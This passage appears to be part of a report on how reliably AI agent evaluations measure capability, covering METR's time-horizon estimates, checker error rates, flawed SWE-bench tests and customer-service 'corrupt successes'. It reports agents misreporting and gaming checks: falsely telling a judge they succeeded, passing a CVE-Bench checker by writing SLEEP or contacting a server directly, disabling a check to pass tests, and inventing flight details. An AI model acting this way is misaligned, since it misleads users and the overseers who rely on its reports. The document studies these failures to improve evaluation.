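In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how far its estimates depend on its own choices. The immediate cause was a mistake. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The analysis then varied other parts of the method. The effects are largest for recent models, whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks:

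| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Different curves | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Within 5–10% for most models, down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly downward for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | Up by perhaps 20%, but anything from 0 to 50% is possible |
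| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Down by 10–15% | Little change |

METR considers the choice of tasks, rather than any of these, the main source of uncertainty, because about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. A different selection could often have halved or doubled a model's horizon.

The choice of curve affects the estimated horizons because a logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, and real agents sometimes fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours, by changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2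 hours.

METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that tolerate failures on easy tasks and a rolling average of the success rate. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Logistic curves with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so reporting both adds no information about which model is more reliable.

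The post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument is that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty, while tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But METR fits its curve to the success rates on all the tasks, including the hard ones, so much of this variation should already be in the estimate. The rolling average makes no assumption about difficulty, and a tenfold error would be hard to reconcile with results that differ only twofold between methods.

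Nguyen and Fithian let the difficulty of a task for AI models rise with human time along a curve of any shape, instead of a straight line against the logarithm of human time. The resulting curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their estimates predicted results on held-out task families better than a logistic baseline did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction affects the history of progress more than the figures for current models.

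### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks or their solutions in training, which would inflate its measured horizon. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, and for most models they changed little.

The exception was Opus 4.6, whose 40% fall is almost entirely explained by the jump in its RE-Bench results described earlier. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public, so removing the public tasks also removes a set of eight-hour tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of exposure to the public tasks from skill at this kind of task. A cleaner test would need private tasks of the same kind and length.

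### The clock on the other side

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of 4. The times are least certain for the longest tasks. The 228-task suite introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

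Errors in the estimated task lengths don't average out. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR therefore expects a correction to lower the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of the correction, it added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extended the trend backwards to zero noise. It has no data with less noise than the original estimates, so the range of possible answers is very wide.

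METR's task lengths come only from people who succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish, so leaving that attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. For the strongest models, this would roughly cancel METR's 30% reduction for noise, although neither correction is well established.

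The same reanalysis carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by a modest 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If the people METR timed were all faster, or all slower, than the skilled people readers have in mind, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

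### The trend is firmer than the numbers

An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had also been more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together.

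Some errors would change the measured growth rate, though. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Kwa and colleagues also repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues with estimated times for engineers who know the code. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. One possible reason they give is that the SWE-bench estimates understate how long contractors would need for the easier issues, which would make the doubling time look shorter.

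The choice of tasks can bend the trend as well. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and it published the doubling times for both:

| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the other two, progress looks faster because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. (These figures predate the correction of the fitting mistake.)

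The confidence interval for a single strong model can be so wide that the central estimate means little. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the model had solved nearly all of the suite.

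### Where the estimates stood in November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It needed longer ones, and on 20 November it published an update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

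*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours), and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. It credits both figures to The Information. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

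Progress has also outpaced the projection in the 2025 paper, which put a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes just over two doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around the middle of 2027. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way on such long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that the relationship could flatten or steepen beyond 30 hours, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal the change.

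The new update also tested judgement, where the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do a week of research that requires deciding what is worth doing.

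## How often automatic checkers are wrong

Every measure so far, from the average reward to the time horizon, relies on the checker's verdicts, which are often wrong. False passes raise the success rate and false fails lower it, so the errors partly cancel, and the rate can be nearly right even when the checker is wrong about many episodes.

### From error rates to a success rate

Let q be the genuine success rate, s the share of genuine successes that the checker passes, and f the share of failures that it also passes. Then:

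recorded success rate = sq + f(1 − q)

Suppose an agent genuinely succeeds in 30% of 1,000 episodes, and the checker passes 85% of the successes and 5% of the failures:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Task not done | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The recorded success rate of 29% is only one percentage point below the genuine rate, even though the checker was wrong about 80 episodes. Of the 290 recorded successes, 35 are false passes. These errors matter little to someone who only wants the overall rate, but a developer who trains an agent to imitate the recorded successes would be training it on 35 failures.

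The formula can also be written as f + (s − f)q. With this checker, an agent that never succeeds scores 5% and a perfect agent scores 85%. The errors cancel when the true success rate is 25%. The checker overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. It also multiplies the gap between two agents' success rates by s − f, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 8.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge overstates any true success rate below 75%. If it reports 30%, the true rate could be zero.

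### Correcting the total by hand

Solving the formula for q gives the correction:

q = (recorded success rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges.

To use this correction, testers must estimate s and f, which they can do by grading some episodes by hand. Suppose they find 100 successes and 100 failures, and the checker passed 85 of the successes and 5 of the failures. The estimates are then s = 0.85 and f = 0.05, so a checker's success rate of 0.29 is corrected to (0.29 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.30.

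The correction has its own margin of error, because s and f come from a limited sample. If p is the recorded rate over n episodes, and people graded m₁ successes and m₀ failures by hand, then approximately:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² s(1 − s)/m₁) / (s − f)

In the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 36%. The uncorrected rate's standard error is only 1.4 points, but that figure ignores the checker's mistakes. Running more episodes shrinks only the first term under the square root. For the judge in Lee and colleagues' example, with a recorded rate of 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 hand-graded answers, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

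Testers can also grade random samples of both the passes and the fails. In the example, 88% of the passes and 6.3% of the fails are genuine successes, so the genuine success rate is 0.29 × 0.88 + 0.71 × 0.063 = 0.30. Testers need both samples because checking only the passes can only lower the score, and checking only the fails can only raise it.

### When the checker treats agents differently

If a checker accepts the same share of real successes (s) and the same share of failures (f) for two agents, and s is greater than f, its errors shrink the gap between the agents' measured success rates but don't reverse it, except by chance. If s or f differs between the agents, the errors can reverse the gap.

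Suppose a second agent succeeds on 35% of tasks but phrases its answers unusually, so the checker passes only 70% of its successes, along with 5% of its failures. Its recorded rate is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 27.8%, below the first agent's 29%, even though the first agent succeeds less often. Correcting the second agent's score with the first agent's error rates widens this false lead from 1.3 points to 1.6, because the correction divides by s − f, which is less than 1.

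*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger reversal with real models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so both wrong results looked reliable.

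The judge's s − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers hardly depended on whether the answers were right. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval for Gemma's lead then ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which starts from the hand-graded average and uses the judge only to refine it, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

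The experiment shows that a correction cannot compensate for a bad judge, but it used single answers to exam questions, so it doesn't show how often judges misrank agents. Fiedler recommends that testers publish s, f and s − f for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when s − f is low or differs between models.

### Web agents graded three ways

The best evidence on checkers for web agents comes from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,302 episodes by running four agents on 351 tasks from five test suites, which included shopping, forum posts and office software. Six experts reviewed the episodes' screenshots, actions and written reasoning to judge whether the agents had succeeded. For 1,106 of the episodes, the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 model judges and of the suites' own checkers,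 which mostly apply fixed rules to the answer or the final state.

| Agent | Experts | Suites' own rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% |

(Llama 3.3 cannot read images, so it skipped one of the five suites.)

The rules understated every agent's overall success rate, and the GPT-4o judge overstated it. But the judge understated success on some suites. On WorkArena++, a set of complex office tasks, it put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 11.5%, while the experts put it at 18.4%.

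The rules also ranked the models differently from the experts, putting Qwen2.5-VL 3 points ahead of GPT-4o instead of 9 points behind. On one suite, WebArena, the rules and the judge both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, and the experts disagreed with both.

Lù and colleagues report two measures of accuracy. *Precision* is the share of recorded successes that were genuine. *Recall* is the share of genuine successes that the checker passed, which is s in the formula. The last two columns below follow from their published figures:

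| Checker | Precision | Recall | Failures passed (f) | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 15% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 14% |

The rules and the judge made errors at about the same rate, but the rules missed nearly half of the successful runs, while the judge passed three times as many failed runs as the rules did. Rules are therefore safer for picking successful runs to train on. The judge gave a better estimate of the success rate, at about 32%, compared with 18% from the rules and 27% from the experts. None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%.

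The experts can also be wrong. When a second expert graded the GPT-4o agent's WebArena episodes, the two agreed on 89.3% of them. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, but some of the checkers' apparent errors are probably cases on which reasonable people disagree.

### Why the judges got it wrong

Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account. In one episode, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed it. In another, the task was to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge passed that too.

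The judge also overlooked parts of the instruction. A user asked an agent to *buy* the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge's explanation described a completed purchase.

An experiment with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, also suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's account. With a screenshot of the final page, its precision was 64.5% and its recall 78.3%. Without the screenshot or any other record of the final page, they fell only to 60.7% and 73.9%, so most of its verdicts evidently didn't depend on what that page showed.

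Judges were much worse at detecting unintended side effects, such as purchases the user had not asked for. The GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the episodes in which the experts saw a risk of side effects, but only 8% of its warnings were right, so a tester could not use it to find out whether an agent had done damage.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are probably better, but even a stronger model can judge some agents poorly. Gemma 4 31B, the newer of the two judges that Fiedler tested, had an s − f of only 0.18 when judging Gemma 3's biology answers.

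### Errors typical of each kind of checker

Zhu and colleagues found flawed outcome checks in seven of the ten test suites they audited. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has separate questions for each kind of checker, because each tends to fail in its own way:

| Kind of checker | Typical false pass | Typical false fail | What catches the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The answer contains the stored phrase but negates it, or lists every possible answer | The right answer in other words, or inside a longer sentence | Trying the matcher on rephrased, negated and padded answers |
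| State comparison | A trivial change matches the stored state, or damage elsewhere goes unnoticed | A valid end state that the designers did not store | Listing every valid end state, and also comparing what should not have changed |
| Software tests | Code that is wrong in a case the tests do not cover | Correct code that lacks a name or detail the tests expect | Measuring which code the tests run, and trying both wrong solutions and unusual correct ones |
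| Model judge | A failed run that the agent describes as a success | A genuine success on a long or complex task | Comparing its verdicts with hand grading, and repeating them to see if they change |

Text matching can reject correct answers and accept poor ones within the same suite. One WebArena task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the checker rejected the answer because only the exact words "Acadia National Park" counted. People who rescored WebShop purchases by hand also found that strict matching had given shoppers too little credit. On other WebArena tasks, the checker only tests whether the answer contains a stored phrase, so an agent can pass with a reply full of irrelevant material.

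Zhu and colleagues concluded that WebArena overstates success by 1.4 to 5.2%, while Lù and colleagues concluded that it understates success by a wide margin. These findings are compatible because Zhu and colleagues measured only flaws that let failures pass, which appear to be the smaller source of error. The figures that Lù and colleagues published for WebArena imply that about 5% of all episodes were failures scored as passes and about 18% were successes scored as failures.

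State comparison caused the largest error in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, so the delay reveals the answer. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, but didn't check that the database had executed it, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in its query. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

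For another CVE-Bench attack, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The checker recorded only whether something had contacted the server, so the agent, which was on the same network, could pass by contacting it directly. Zhu and colleagues noticed the problem when trial runs kept passing. After they blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, had the opposite problem. Its checkers located items on live websites by their position in the page's code, and 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks broke when the websites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That equals the share of tasks that broke, so the estimate appears to assume that the agent would otherwise have passed all of them, and it is best read as an upper limit. Storing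 a fixed copy of each website would prevent such errors.

KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors. It runs each program on random inputs and compares the output with that of a reference program. The inputs' values varied, but their size and layout in memory did not, so a program that worked for only one size and layout could pass. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Random inputs can also be useless for other reasons. For example, the common function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a test of it that uses only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero.

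### Tests that pass wrong code

Researchers have studied the checkers of SWE-bench more closely than any others. This suite takes bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and writes a patch, which is an edit to the project's code. The checker then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each task to screen out unclear issues and unfair tests.

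The developers wrote their tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, so they don't catch every incorrect fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an early hand check of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed the tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents that had passed the SWE-bench Verified checker. The checker runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which lowered the agents' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

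To find errors that the full tests also miss, Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results. The model produced such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that differs from the developers' fix can still be correct, because an issue often allows more than one behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that success rates were a little over 6 percentage points too high.

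One wrong patch was for a geometry program that should reject points with imaginary coordinates but, in a certain mode, also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent turned the check off in that mode. The error message in the bug report disappeared and the patch passed, but the program now accepted points it should have rejected.

Even a few errors can change a close ranking. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the program that reads the test results. This exposed 169 wrong patches and changed 11 of 45 positions on the leaderboard. The top two agents, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, both fell to 53.6%.

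The highest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to strengthen the tests in two stages. The model first wrote new tests for each issue and added more for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and tests to reject them. It also wrote correct variants of the developers' fix and loosened any test that rejected one of these variants.

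The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the old tests. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first. The old tests had therefore inflated some agents' scores more than others'.

The model's initial tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more lines raised this only to 198, while the second stage, writing wrong patches, raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, so high coverage is weak evidence that a checker is accurate.

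The 19.8% figure is uncertain because stronger tests can be unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and had to correct those for 53 tasks, which required details of the developers' own fix. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. One issue asked for a change in how a program passes a password to a database. The developers' fix also converts any non-text password, such as a number, to text. The original tests used only a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion had passed. The new test uses non-text passwords and rejects all 25. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, although a developer might reasonably have thought the issue did not ask for the conversion.

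Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a newer suite that requires larger code changes in several programming languages. On 150 of its tasks, the same method lowered success rates by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct code

All of these studies re-examined patches that had passed, so they could find only false passes. OpenAI started from the failures, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

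- 35.5% had tests that insist on a particular way of writing the fix. In one case the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for things that the issue did not request. In one case the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees the description of only one.
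- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full suite. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate. If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining failures could therefore have been the tests' fault. (Some models do pass tasks of this kind, partly because they have seen the solutions in training.)

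About a fifth of the passing patches may be wrong, and about a sixth of the tasks may reject correct patches. These audit results can't be added together to give the true success rate, and nobody has graded a random sample of both passes and fails by hand. We therefore don't know whether SWE-bench Verified's scores are too high or too low overall, or by how much.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five software engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about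 30% of the suite is broken.

The engineers and the AI-assisted review differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Both looked only at the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. Even if it solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the issue.

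A few tests require the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task about an operator that should return "true" when a value is absent from a list. A bug in the project's original code made it return "true" when the value was present, and the suite copied its tests from before the developers fixed it. The test expects "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, even though 3 is not in the list, so a correct patch fails and one that keeps the bug can pass.

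The data company Datacurve reviewed individual attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the checkers gave the wrong verdict on about a third of them, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was presenting a rival test suite at the time, so it had an interest in the result, but the figure is in line with OpenAI's audit.

Repeated runs do not average out errors like these. If a test expects a function name that the task description never mentions, it will reject every correct patch that uses another name. Eight runs that each produce such a patch will give eight false failures and a success rate that looks precise. The standard errors in published results do not account for this kind of mistake. Testers can reduce it only by repairing or removing the faulty tasks, or by grading enough episodes by hand to correct the total.

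## Whether people would accept work that passes the test

A checker can work as its designers intended and still pass work that people would reject, because it covers only part of what they wanted. Software tests show whether a program gives the right output, but not whether another developer could read or maintain it. An airline's database shows which booking the agent changed, but not whether the agent misinformed the customer. Fixing faulty tests doesn't solve this problem; someone also has to review the parts of the work that the checker doesn't cover.

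### Code that works but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same coding work both by running tests and by reading the code. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes stays whole. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, never saw the tests, which developers had written for the original human solutions.

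The agent passed all of a task's tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. The tasks were not unusually hard. They took people 1.3 hours on average, and the model's time horizon was about an hour, so the pass rate was roughly as expected.

METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and asked whether a maintainer could merge each one, meaning add it to the project, without substantial extra work. The answer was no for all 15, including the four that had passed every test:

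| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Number of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 2 |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but weak evidence that the submission met the other four requirements. The four passing submissions still had some value. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of them mergeable, about a third of the time the average task had taken a maintainer.

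Four submissions is a small sample. Even if half of all such work were mergeable, all four would fail about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. But every submission had at least three of the five problems, so none would have been mergeable even if the reviewers had excused one problem, such as missing tests.

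### Maintainers review patches that passed

In a later and larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the suite's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed the patches as they normally would, except that they could not run the project's usual automatic checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

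Code review is partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test success rates, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

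The adjustment is reasonable but rough. A 68% rate on 47 patches has a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 81%, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its intervals. The gap would be about 17 points with a rate of 55% and about 30 points with a rate of 81%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which would raise the human rate and make the gap look too wide.

The maintainers were probably not rejecting patches only over small details. They also rated how close each patch was to something they would merge, and the human patches averaged 90%. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

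The study also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 failed patches on 27 issues found valid work on only one issue, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be nearly one in five. OpenAI found that some of the suite's tests are too strict. If those tests rejected many good patches here, the true gap would be smaller.

Some of the patches the maintainers rejected didn't solve the issue or broke other code. These are false passes from a faulty checker, and better tests could catch them. Other rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which an incomplete checker misses because it tests only the program's behaviour. The mix of reasons differed between models. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, while the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5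 was in quality.

The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code. The agents got one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. METR also points out that maintainers may judge code differently once agents write and review more of it.

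### The right result by the wrong procedure

In customer service, the final state of a database can be correct even though the agent broke a rule or told the customer something false. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a *corrupt success*. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, and counted an episode as a success only if it passed the suite's own checker and also met six criteria:

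- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- *Policy faithfulness*: the agent described those rules correctly.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent did what it told the customer it had done.
- *Data faithfulness*: the agent reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- *Intent adherence*: the agent respected the customer's stated preferences.
- *Question fulfilment*: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

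GPT-5 judged episodes using the policy, the task details and the whole transcript, and a single violation disqualified an episode.

| Model | Retail, recorded success | Retail, without violations | Airline, recorded success | Airline, without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

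At least 27% of each model's recorded successes involved a violation, and for Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks the share was 78%. Consistency fell even more when violations counted as failures. GPT-5 passed all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%, the best violation-free result of any model in either domain.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline episodes that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. The false alarms included cases where the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different. The check covers only flagged episodes, so if the judge missed violations elsewhere, the true share of corrupt successes is higher.

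The severity of the violations is harder to judge. GPT-5 often promised an action after the customer had confirmed it and then didn't carry it out. Mistral-Large-3 made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. A company would presumably reject those episodes, but it might tolerate a slightly inaccurate explanation of a rule in an otherwise correct booking. The six-part test counts both as failures. Like other full-marks rules, it requires an episode to meet every criterion, so adding criteria tends to lower the success rate even when an agent does well on each one. GPT-5 met each criterion, taken separately, in at least 84% of its airline episodes. The 27–78% range is therefore the share of successes with any detected flaw, and a company would probably refuse a smaller share. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would give a more useful figure.

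### Satisfied customers whose task failed

One alternative to automatic checks, which miss so much, is to ask people whether they were happy with the result. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested this on τ²-bench, where they could compare ratings of a conversation with the checker's result. They collected about 3,700 transcripts from 25 agents, built from 14 models at different temperature settings, and had language models rate them. Three people also rated a sample of 150 transcripts from 1 to 7.

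The agent failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying (a score of 5 or more), compared with 57.3% of all conversations in the sample. A high satisfaction rating therefore gave almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded, and neither did the panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness or willingness to return. The three raters agreed fairly well, so random disagreement doesn't explain the result.

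On the full set, where 40.2% of episodes failed, Bodhwani and colleagues compared two ways of instructing a model judge:

| What the judge saw and rated | Failure rate among conversations it approved |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation, as a shopper rating how it felt | 32.7% |
| The conversation, the goal and the agent's actions, as a supervisor rating policy and resolution | 20.0% |

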